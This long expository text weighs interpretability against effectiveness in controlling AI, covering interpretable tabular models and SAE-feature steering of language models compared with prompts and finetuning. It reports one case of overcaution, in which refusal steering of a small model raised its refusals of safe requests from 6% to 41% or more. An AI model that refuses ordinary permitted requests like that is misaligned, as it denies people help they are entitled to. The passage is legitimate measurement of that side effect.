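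That result concerns the worst case, and practical cases are often easier. Rudin and colleagues report that an algorithm took 8.1 seconds to find a decision tree with seven leaves that matched the best opaque models on a set of loan data. But in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for a sparse structure took significantly longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax", which wouldn't appear in a comparison of accuracy alone.

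### When many models are nearly as good as the best

Even with unlimited data, readability costs nothing if a readable model is among the best. Rudin and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation for tables of noisy data about people, such as credit files and medical records. Their argument rests on the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after a Japanese film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. In machine learning, it means that many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is within a tolerance $\theta$ of the lowest:

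$$\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all models under consideration, $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data, and $\hat{f}$ is the model that minimizes it.

If the Rashomon set is large and simple models are spread throughout $\mathcal{F}$, the Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Semenova and colleagues first calculate this probability for simple models drawn at random from $\mathcal{F}$. If a share $r$ of all models is nearly optimal, the chance that at least one of $n$ simple models is nearly optimal is about $1 - (1 - r)^n$. With 459 simple models, that chance is 99% if $r$ is 1%, but less than half a percent if $r$ is one in 100,000.

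Semenova and colleagues concede that nobody picks simple models at random, so they also prove a more realistic version. It requires that every nearly optimal complex model has a simple model close to it, that models close together have similar errors, and that the Rashomon set is large compared with the distance between a complex model and its simple neighbour. If the simple models are all clustered in one part of the space, even a large Rashomon set may contain none of them. They admit that most of these conditions are hard to verify in practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes an easier test that they suggested, which is to run several very different algorithms on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a simple model.

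They also looked at how error changes as models become more complex, using decision trees of growing depth and polynomials of growing degree. On all 52 datasets they downloaded from a public repository, the lowest training error fell at first and then levelled off, after which extra complexity did little to reduce it.

Noise helps explain why restricting a model to a simple form can leave it about as accurate. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon sets (the sets of nearly optimal models), relative to the set of all models. When outcomes are unpredictable, a complex model fits accidents in its training data and does badly on held-out cases. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models is nearly optimal. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends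 partly on illnesses and job losses that no model, including a neural network, can predict from a credit file.

The loan data mentioned earlier came from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, which released them for a competition to explain opaque models. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organizers thought that no model of these data could be both accurate and interpretable. An eight-layer neural network predicted defaults with 72.2% accuracy, and boosted decision trees with 72.3%. A readable model, which adds up a few sub-scores for different aspects of a credit history, reached 73.8%. Since accuracy varied by about two points between test samples, the three models are best treated as equally accurate.

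A larger and more recent comparison gave the same result. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, scored 0.8430 on data from 88,413 respondents. Four opaque alternatives, including a neural network and a large pretrained model called TabICL, scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences under 0.005 as equivalent. TabPFN v2, another pretrained model, scored 0.0042 below the EBM, which was too close to that limit for the researchers to call the two equivalent. They attribute the gap to TabPFN v2 being given only a sample of the data. The EBM also took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for everyone, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

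Simple models don't always do so well on tabular data, however. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several readable models on six datasets. On one about diabetes, letting an EBM use pairs of inputs as well as single ones raised its score only from 0.829 to 0.831, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, an EBM with one curve per input had a typical error of about 100 rentals, while an EBM that could also use pairs had an error of 49. Inputs interact strongly in these data. The hour of day, for example, presumably matters differently on working days and at weekends. This is a vocabulary gap, because a sum of separate curves can't express such interactions, and adding pairs closed much of it. But Koike argues that the fitted maps for pairs are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what is known about the subject. A version limited to 15 smooth, single-peaked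 maps had an error of 66. Across these three models, the error fell steeply as the parts became harder to read.

Public leaderboards seem to show that restricting models to forms people can read makes them less effective, because opaque pretrained models now do very well on them. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053, using the Elo rating system from chess. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000, and a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 1,676 for its pretrained model, which implies about 49 wins for every loss against the default forest. Even so, the model ranked only 11th of 99 entries.

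Elo ratings count wins and ignore margins. In the cardiovascular study, TabICL's 0.8440 against 0.8430 would have counted as a win, though the researchers had decided that such a difference didn't matter. So a model can top a leaderboard while improving very little on a readable model. The default forest isn't readable either, so its rating doesn't measure the gap between readable and opaque models. The size of that gap on a particular task is a better guide than the ranking to how much effectiveness is lost by using a readable model.

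### Whether the tie carries over to language models

Rudin and colleagues limit their claim to noisy tabular data and accept that neural networks are the clear choice for text and images. They also describe two situations in which simple models should do worse. The first is when a complicated rule produces the outputs without any noise, because very few models then come close to the best one. The second is when a simple model has to approximate a model that someone has already chosen. It must then reproduce that model's function, however complicated, and can't substitute a simpler one that predicts equally well.

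The second situation describes an SAE fairly well, because an SAE approximates a finished model. Madsen and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model with named concepts from the start, so that training could settle on a readable solution.

Steering, however, only needs to change one behaviour, so it doesn't require a copy of the whole model. Work by Venkatesh and Kurapath and by Braun and colleagues suggests that many different vectors can do this about equally well, so steering vectors appear to have a large Rashomon set of their own.

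Whether that set contains a labelled feature depends on whether every good complex solution has a simple one nearby, a condition that is hard to meet in a space with thousands of dimensions. If 34 million features pointed in random directions in a space with 4,000 dimensions, the one closest to a given target would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09, so the two would be almost at right angles. The real odds are better because features in a trained SAE aren't random, and because a feature has to match only the target vector's effect and can differ from it in directions that don't affect later layers. A sum of several features can come closer, but each added feature makes the control harder to follow.

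Readable controls might also match opaque ones on tasks where human judgments are noisy. People often disagree about whether a reply is flattering or a message offensive, so even an ideal classifier would often contradict an individual rater. A simple filter or reward model could come close to the ideal classifier's accuracy, as simple models did with loan defaults. People disagree much less about whether a proof or a computer program is correct, so less of the error is unavoidable and an opaque model has more room to do better.

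### Whether people can learn the missing concepts

The list of readable controls, which the subset argument treats as fixed, can also grow. If people learn a new concept, controls built from it become readable, and the best readable control gets better or stays the same. For a concept bottleneck model with an incomplete set of concepts, learning the missing concepts might be the only way to recover the lost effectiveness without giving up readability.

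Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether experts could learn concepts from a machine that plays better than they do. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without imitating human games. They searched its activations for directions that represented concepts, and kept those that a second network could learn from examples and that appeared to go beyond what human games contain. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions. All four did better when they tried new positions of the same kind.

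The study had only four players, and practice alone may explain part of their improvement. The grandmasters also learned from positions and moves. Their better play shows that they could use an idea, but a readable control needs parts whose meaning a person can state and check. An auditor can't inspect a pattern that a grandmaster recognizes but can't describe. Still, the study is evidence that people can learn some concepts they can't name today.

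A thought experiment about Go suggests that a restriction can make a player less effective. In it, a master may play only moves that can be justified in words. Much of the master's strength is a sense of which positions look promising, built up over thousands of games, and nobody can trace that sense back to particular games or reasons. The rule would force the master to give up strong moves that feel right for weaker ones that are easier to defend. Similarly, AlphaGo, the earlier DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, uses a search through possible continuations that can be written out move by move, but it evaluates the resulting positions with a neural network that outputs no reasons.

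The rule could also weaken the master's play without making it more readable. The master might still choose moves by feel and then look for an argument that fits, so the explanation would be understandable but not faithful. If a student then refuted the argument, the master might abandon a good move even though the choice had never depended on that argument. A developer who demands a label for every direction in a network runs the same risk, because a language model asked to label a direction will produce something plausible whether or not the direction has a describable meaning.

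The two cases are compatible because they concern different periods of time. The Go master has to move now, using only the words already available, so the restriction has its full effect. The grandmasters had time to study, and the vocabulary grew. How far it can grow is unknown, and AI systems may pick up new concepts faster than people can learn them. Some judgements may also depend on the sum of thousands of weak patterns, so no single missing concept would explain them. A person could learn to recognize each pattern and still be unable to follow the sum. Each added concept would then improve the trade-off curve, even long after the list had become too long to read.

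## Steering with labelled features compared with other methods

Steering is where it is easiest to measure how much effectiveness is lost by restricting a control to nameable parts, because labelled features and dense vectors are added to the model at the same place and in the same way. In a large comparison by Wu and colleagues in January 2025, labelled features steered much less effectively than prompts, averaging 0.165 against 0.894 on a scale from 0 to 2. Later papers narrowed the gap by choosing features differently. But the methods differ in much more than readability, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing what each method does.

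### How the methods work

Suppose a developer wants a model to mention baseball in every answer. The developer could compute a difference in means, the dense vector described earlier, from answers with and without baseball, and add it at every token. Computing the vector doesn't involve testing whether adding it makes the model mention baseball.

With an SAE, the developer looks up a feature labelled "baseball". The formula given earlier clamps the feature, which means setting it to a fixed value, but the developer can also add a fixed amount to its current value. If the feature is at 3 and the strength is 10, clamping takes it to 10 and adding takes it to about 13. Adding can therefore steer the model too strongly in text that is already full of baseball. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) suggests this as one reason why clamping worked better when steering Llama 3.1 8B to talk constantly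 about the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues found that adding worked better on Gemma models, so they used it.

Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which Wu and colleagues introduced, also adds a single direction $w$, but training chooses that direction partly for its effect. Each token's activation $h_j$ first gets a detection score, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)$. The method averages the $k$ highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of $w$ to every activation:

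$$h_i' = h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)\right) w$$

Training then adjusts $w$ to make the example answers about baseball as probable as possible, with a penalty on detection scores outside the top $k$. The same direction therefore has to both detect baseball and make the model write about it. After training, the developer steers with $w$ in the same way as with a difference in means. Wu and colleagues say ReFT-r1 has interpretability advantages over prompting. But $w$ is a dense vector named after its training examples, so it isn't a readable control.

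Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the model's weights. A weight matrix $W$ with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. LoRA leaves them alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, training sets only 64,000 numbers. The size and direction of the resulting change depend on the activation that passes through the matrix, so LoRA can have different effects at different tokens, whereas a steering vector adds the same vector at every token. A related method, LoReFT, makes a learned low-rank edit to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

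With prompting, another language model writes an instruction to work baseball into every response, and the developer places it before the user's request. This does not directly change the model's weights or activations. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions.

### What AxBench found

Wu and colleagues tested these methods at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features, so if the labels were right, every concept had a matching feature and there should have been no vocabulary gap. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers containing the concept, and the model to be steered wrote an equal number without it. For methods with adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept.

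They also measured how well each method could detect the concept in a text, using AUROC. This is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score, 2B (mean of two layers) | Steering score, 9B (mean of two layers) | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
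| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

The labelled feature scored 0.729 below the prompt but only 0.074 below the difference in means, and the second gap shrank to 0.018 at layer 31 of the larger model. Several dense vectors scored lower than the labelled feature, including the linear probe, a direction trained to separate texts with the concept from texts without it. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, but it scored more than twice as high as the difference in means. So on this benchmark, training a direction for its effect mattered far more than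 choosing one from outside the dictionary.

The results are similar when the methods are compared concept by concept. With a tie counted as half a win, prompts beat the labelled feature on 94.5% of concepts and ReFT-r1 beat it on 81.8%. The difference in means, the simplest dense direction, beat it on only 58.7%, so the labelled feature was at least as good for a large minority of concepts.

At least 83% of replies steered with a labelled feature got a zero for the concept, for relevance to the instruction, or for fluency. This follows from their average score of 0.165, because every reply without a zero rating scores at least 1. By the same calculation, at least 76% of replies steered with the difference in means and at least 45% of those steered with ReFT-r1 got a zero on one or more of these ratings.

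Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The concepts may also be a poor test. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, chose not to reuse them because many are very specific, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems". Such a concept is hard to work naturally into an answer about dinner recipes. But prompting still averaged more than 1 on the 9B model, so odd concepts can't explain the whole gap.

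### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the SAE feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the best methods, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Detection and steering also differed among dense vectors, where the linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference in means but steered less than half as well.

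One reason is that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction that adds it. Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers. The first is the amount of baseball in the text plus the text's length, and the second is the length alone. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the amount of baseball, so the best detector is the direction (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activations raises baseball by two units and lowers length by one. Adding (1, 0) raises baseball by one unit without changing the length.

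A difference in means can avoid this problem. If long and short texts are equally common in both groups, the lengths cancel and the result points along (1, 0). This may be why it steered better than the probe. SAEs have separate encoder and decoder directions, and Jørgensen and Hansen argue for steering with the decoder's, since the encoder's may not reflect only the concept of interest. Wu and colleagues did use the decoder's direction, so some other problem must have made their features less effective.

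A more likely cause is that later layers may not use a feature to produce words about its subject. A feature that responds to baseball may help the model interpret a question about a pitcher, but turning the feature up won't necessarily make the model mention baseball unprompted.

Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if projected directly onto the model's output vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," strongly amplified the feature, and measured how far the listed tokens rose in rank and probability.

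In a sample of 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the middle layers mostly scored low on both. The few features that scored high on both often produced associated words instead of the expected ones. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

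A label written from the texts that activate a feature describes what the feature responds to, so it can be wrong for steering even if it describes those texts perfectly. The output score can also miss features that affect the output, because it only measures whether a feature promotes a short list of words. A feature for flattery or evasiveness might change a reply a lot without favouring any particular 20 tokens.

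### Selecting features by their effect

Screening a dictionary by output score is easy because it needs only one pass through the model for each feature and no examples of the concept. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, discarding features with low output scores nearly doubled the average steering score of the rest, to 0.546. At layer 31, Arad and colleagues raised the average from 0.387 to 0.470. Wu and colleagues had reported scores at that layer for two trained methods, 0.401 for ReFT-r1 and 0.580 for LoRA, so the selected features seem to outperform ReFT-r1 and come closer to LoRA.

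The starting value of 0.387 makes this comparison less secure. Wu and colleagues measured only 0.140 for the same kind of steering at the same layer. Arad and colleagues got 0.387 when they repeated the experiment without discarding any features, so the rerun alone accounts for three-quarters of the apparent improvement at layer 31, from 0.140 to 0.470. At layer 20, it accounts for about 29%. Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher starting value could come from different test instructions, since the originals were not public, or from unstable ratings by the language model that acts as judge.

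The later study reran only the SAE features and took the scores for LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompting from the original paper. If its instructions were easier or its judge more generous than the original's, those methods would presumably have scored higher too. The improvement within the later study is sound evidence that selecting features by their effect helps, at least for the concepts that survive the screening. The claim that labelled features have caught up with trained methods, however, relies on comparing scores from two different experiments.

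### Relabelling features with human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen focused on the labels, using the Stack Exchange tags mentioned earlier. They took posts from 11 forums, including those on cooking, law and sports, and counted an SAE feature as firing on a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. A feature matched a tag well if it fired on most posts with that tag and few others, with a heavy penalty for false alarms. They then removed features with very low output scores and tags with too few posts, and kept the 50 best feature-label pairs.

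For each pair, they clamped the feature at 20 different strengths in Gemma 2 9B and chose the best by cross-validation, so that the replies used to choose a strength weren't also used to score it. They tuned the procedure on layer 32 and then applied it to the held-out layer 17. The features came close to the LoRA scores from AxBench on several forums, but prompting still did better.

Better labels explain only part of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen put the original Neuronpedia labels back on their selected features, the features still steered better than randomly chosen ones, so matching against the tags had also selected features that steer well. This was true even without the output score, which made only a modest difference. Features that were good at detection also steered well here, unlike in AxBench, possibly because a tag such as "baseball" covers a whole post, so a matching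 feature has to respond to the topic throughout the text rather than to a single word.

The comparison with LoRA has several weaknesses. Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA scores that Wu and colleagues had measured on other concepts and at other layers, instead of training a LoRA on their own tags. Their concepts seem easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. LoRA might have improved by a similar amount on these concepts.

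The borrowed scores may also understate what LoRA can do. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on AxBench's 500 concepts, after training at four learning rates on Gemma 2 2B. Wu and colleagues had reported about 0.64 for that model. The two tests used different instructions and reply lengths, so the gap shows how much a LoRA reference score depends on the set-up, but it doesn't measure the benefit of tuning.

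Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that they chose a separate strength for each feature, and say that AxBench used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, so tuning by feature was not new. Jørgensen and Hansen did test more strengths on more instructions, which probably reduced fitting error.

Selecting the 50 best pairs matters most for a developer, because it starts from features that match some tag well, whereas a developer starts from a behaviour and needs a feature for it. As an invented example, suppose a developer wants to steer towards 200 topics, of which 50 have features scoring 0.6 and the other 150 have only ordinary features scoring 0.165. The average over all 200 would be about 0.27, barely above AxBench's figure for a difference in means. So the results of Jørgensen and Hansen establish only that some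 labelled features steer well. Showing that most wanted concepts have such a feature would require fixing the list of concepts first and counting those without one as failures.

### Why one strength doesn't fit every feature

Even a well-chosen feature works only within a limited range of strengths. When Louapre asked the steered Llama "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made it answer as a large metal structure, and a strength of 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, the model brought up the Eiffel Tower at 11, but steering had no obvious effect at 8. At 8.5, the best strength overall, steering with one feature scored 0.44, compared with 1.67 for a prompt. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 56% of the steered replies got a zero on at least one rating.

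Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how much the required strength varies between features. They took refusal-related features that had some effect on the output and looked for the lowest strength at which each one raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, that strength ranged from 2 to 10, and 12% of features did not produce the increase at any strength tested. On the 9B model, the share that did not produce it was 3% at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36. A developer who used one strength for all features would leave some without effect and probably break the model with others.

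Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need less steering strength. Khan and colleagues attribute this to overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, pushing along one by 10 also pushes along the other by about 5, which helps if the neighbour promotes the same behaviour. The overlap also complicates the label, because the effect of the "refusal" feature then comes partly from features the developer didn't choose.

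Dense vectors are just as sensitive to steering strength. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered replies on three small models, using 150 concepts that ranged from emojis to the persona of a caring peer. Across all the strengths they tried, steering with a difference-in-means vector succeeded in only 16% to 22% of attempts, depending on the model. The concept didn't appear when the strength was too low, and the model became incoherent when it was too high. The success rate at the best strength for each concept would be higher, but that strength varied greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts. The narrow range of workable strengths is therefore a weakness of adding a fixed vector, whether or not the vector has a human-readable label.

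### What steering does to other abilities

Jørgensen and Hansen found that features brought in the intended topic almost as well as prompts did, so most of the remaining gap came from fluency and how well the replies answered the user's request. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and AxBench's ratings would not measure any damage outside the reply.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, checked whether a steered model could still answer exam questions. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and sets those features to new values. The researchers steered for 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or concise, and asked 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 school, university and professional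 subjects. GPT-4o-mini rated the replies for coherence and for the target behaviour.

| Model and measure | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: behaviour (out of 5) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 8B: coherence (out of 5) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 8B: MMLU accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% |
| Llama 70B: behaviour (out of 5) | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Llama 70B: coherence (out of 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
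| Llama 70B: MMLU accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% |

The loss of accuracy varied widely with the behaviour. On the 8B model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 61%, but steering towards educational ones reduced it to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Replies with no valid answer were counted as wrong, so some of this loss reflects broken text more than lost knowledge. The larger model lost less accuracy, but still a substantial amount.

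Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, and this stronger effect may explain part of its loss of accuracy. On the 70B model, the prompt barely changed the behaviour score. Sprejer and colleagues also used only the tool's default strength, and they acknowledge that a weaker setting might have preserved more accuracy.

Whatever the right strength is, the experiment can't show that readability caused the damage, because it has no dense vector for comparison. Any push of that size might disrupt the model's reasoning. Testing for an effect of readability would mean building a dense vector from the same examples, adjusting it until the behaviour scores matched, and comparing accuracy. If the dense vector also lost 20 points on the 8B model, the restriction to features would not have reduced accuracy any further there. If it lost only 5, readability could account for up to 15 of the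 20 points.

In an early study, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with a single feature. They recorded the features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tried turning them up, and kept the one that most reliably increased refusals. Clamping this feature at 10 raised refusals of unsafe requests in one test from 58% to 91%. But refusals of safe requests also rose, from 6% to 41%, and accuracy fell from 69% to 59% on MMLU and from 83% to 70% on school mathematics problems. A prompt that told the model to consider safety raised refusals of unsafe requests only to 70%, but it kept both accuracies within about a percentage point of normal.

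O'Brien and colleagues also tried attention steering, which uses no labelled features and instead makes parts of the network give more weight to a highlighted piece of the prompt. The model refused 92% of unsafe requests, almost the same rate as with feature steering. Its capabilities suffered almost the same damage, with scores of 56% on MMLU and 69% on the mathematics problems, and it refused even more safe requests (56%). An intervention without readable parts therefore did at least as much harm for about the same benefit. The comparison covers only one feature in one small model, and attention steering isn't a dense vector, so this is weaker evidence than the test described above would provide. It does suggest that the harm came from forcing a change inside the model at every token, including those in harmless requests.

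### Combining features and moving to larger models

Most of these tests steer with one feature. Using several might work better, because SAEs often split an idea among many similar features, and a single one may carry only part of it. Louapre tried eight Eiffel Tower features from four layers and found only a marginal improvement over one. The features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination of strengths.

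Much larger sets of features do better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* compares differences in means with combinations of 100 to 1,500 SAE features. On Llama 2 7B, the difference in means produced the intended sentiment in 45% of replies and the best existing feature method did so in 66%. Adding similar features that the usual ranking had missed raised this to 67%. On Gemma 2 2B, the difference in means reached 42% and the best existing feature method 50%, but the two tied at about 60% on a task that involved settling a conflict between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge.

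*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) builds steering vectors from features without reading their labels. The method records how often each feature fires in texts of the desired kind. It then adds features one at a time, choosing whichever brings the model's expected firing pattern closest to the target, and excludes features that would take the model too far from general text. In the test, the model had to ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as its causes or alternatives. With 100 features on Gemma 2 9B, this steering beat a prompt on five of the seven kinds, while keeping replies fluent and in the right form. Morise reports the best result from many steering strengths, which favours steering somewhat because a fixed prompt has no strength to tune.

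These results show that an SAE's dictionary contains enough to build strong controls, at least for some tasks. They offer little support for readable control, because nobody can follow the joint effect of 100 features, even if each has an accurate label. Morise similarly argues that putting human interpretability first is "not obviously the best route" to effective steering with SAEs.

Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and are far weaker than current systems, so it matters whether the ranking of methods changes with model size. The evidence on larger models mostly concerns dense vectors. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports tests on 300 prompts that required models to explain things through analogies. On Gemma 2 27B, the combined score was 3.18 without steering, 3.98 with a dense vector and 4.62 with a prompt, so the vector achieved a little over half of the prompt's improvement.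 On Qwen 2.5 32B, the scores were 2.98, 3.28 and 4.44 in the same order, and the vector achieved about a fifth. To match prompting on these models, a labelled feature would have to do much better than a dense vector built for the purpose.

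## Separating readability from other causes in steering

When a prompt outscores a labelled feature on AxBench, many differences between the two could explain the gap. The prompt changes the input, while the feature changes the activations at one layer. The feature also needs the right label and the right strength. Comparing the two methods' scores measures only the combined effect of these differences.

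Two kinds of experiment come closer to isolating the effect of readability, because they keep the method fixed. In the first, researchers steer with features from SAEs that differ in how readable their features are, and compare the results. In the second, they take a dense vector that already works, rewrite it as a sum of labelled features, and steer with both versions at the same layer and strength, so that any loss in effectiveness comes from what the rewriting changed.

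### Ninety dictionaries, one way of steering

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. The architectures differ mainly in the rule that determines which features are active. TopK, for instance, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Every SAE had about 16,000 features, and the sparsity levels ran from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

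The researchers measured each SAE's readability by the automated interpretability scores of 1,000 of its features. They then picked 100 of those features at random, steered towards the concept in each label, and averaged the AxBench steering scores. They used five instructions to choose among six steering strengths and five others to score the result.

To compare the two sets of scores, they used Kendall's rank coefficient, which works through the SAEs pair by pair. Take four imaginary SAEs, A to D, listed from least to most readable, with steering scores of 0.12, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.20. They form six pairs. In five of them the more readable SAE also steers better, and only B and C break the pattern. The coefficient is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

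$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

It is 1 if the two orderings match, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Across all 90 SAEs, the coefficient between readability and steering performance was 0.298, so the more readable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The coefficient was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and fell to −0.22 among those with about 520 active features. Each of these groups contains only 15 SAEs, and the 95% confidence interval for the negative value runs from −0.59 to 0.16, so it is weak evidence that readability ever makes steering worse.

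Other causes may explain part of even the overall relation. Sparsity could affect both scores, and when Wang and colleagues compared SAEs only with others of the same sparsity, the average coefficient fell to 0.17, with an interval that just includes zero. Label accuracy also affects both scores. A reply gets a higher steering score if it contains the concept named in the label, so an SAE with more accurate labels should do better on both measures even if its features have no stronger effect on the model.

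### Features chosen for their effect

Most features steer badly, which could hide a relation that holds among the good ones. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for features that change the model's confidence in its next token. In the version they adopted, confidence depends only on the probability $p$ of the likeliest token:

$$C = -\ln p, \qquad \Delta C = C_{\text{steered}} - C_{\text{normal}}$$

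If turning a feature up raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, $C$ falls from 0.69 to 0.11 and $\Delta C$ is about −0.59. The researchers ranked features by the absolute value of $\Delta C$, tested groups of them, and kept the best group for each SAE.

| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
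| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The 52.52% improvement that Wang and colleagues report for selection by confidence over selection by output score is a difference in percentage points. Compared with no selection, selection by output score raised performance by 70% to 80%, and selection by confidence raised it by 104% to 146%. The average difference between these gains is 52.52 points. Comparing the two methods directly, using the last two rows of the table, gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%.

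With only the selected features, the coefficient between readability and steering dropped to 0.08, with a confidence interval that includes zero. An earlier version of the paper reported −0.07, but that figure compared readability with each SAE's percentage improvement, which tends to be largest for SAEs that performed poorly at first.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and utility widens among the most useful features, but they use "gap" to mean a weak correlation, not a loss of effectiveness. If more readable SAEs steered worse, the correlation would be clearly negative. A value near zero suggests that a developer who picks the more readable of two SAEs gives up little or no steering effectiveness on average. It also means that the interpretability score doesn't help developers find the SAE that steers best.

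The result is weaker evidence about the selected features themselves, because the interpretability score still describes the SAE as a whole. The features that steer best could be easier or harder to read than others in the same SAE, and this analysis wouldn't detect it. All 90 SAEs offer labelled features and the study doesn't include a dense vector, so the comparison can't measure how much requiring labelled features reduces effectiveness.

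In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported that on Gemma 2 9B, features from very sparse SAEs, with about 10 active features per token, steered about as well as features from less sparse ones. They contrast this with Wang and colleagues' result, but the two results concern different quantities. Wang and colleagues' coefficient of 0.54 among sparse SAEs means that the more readable ones tend to steer better than the less readable ones, which could be true even if they all steered badly. Jørgensen and Hansen also used carefully selected features, and in Wang and colleagues' data, selection reduced the coefficient for the sparsest SAEs to 0.25, which isn't clearly different from zero.

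### Rewriting a vector that works

The other design starts from a dense vector $v$ and looks for a small set $S$ of labelled features whose weighted sum comes close to it:

$$v \approx \hat{v} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i\, d_i$$

Suppose $v$ is rewritten using two features at right angles to each other, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.4, and that $v$ and both features have length 1. The rewritten vector keeps 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, or 80%, of the squared length. Its cosine similarity with the original is 0.80 / √0.80, or about 0.89. The other 20% is a remainder with no label.

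Despite its cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original, the rewritten vector may not steer as well. It steers exactly as well if later layers respond only to the two features, and does nothing if they respond only to the remainder. The only way to find out how much the remainder matters is to steer with the rewritten vector, and preferably with the remainder alone as well.

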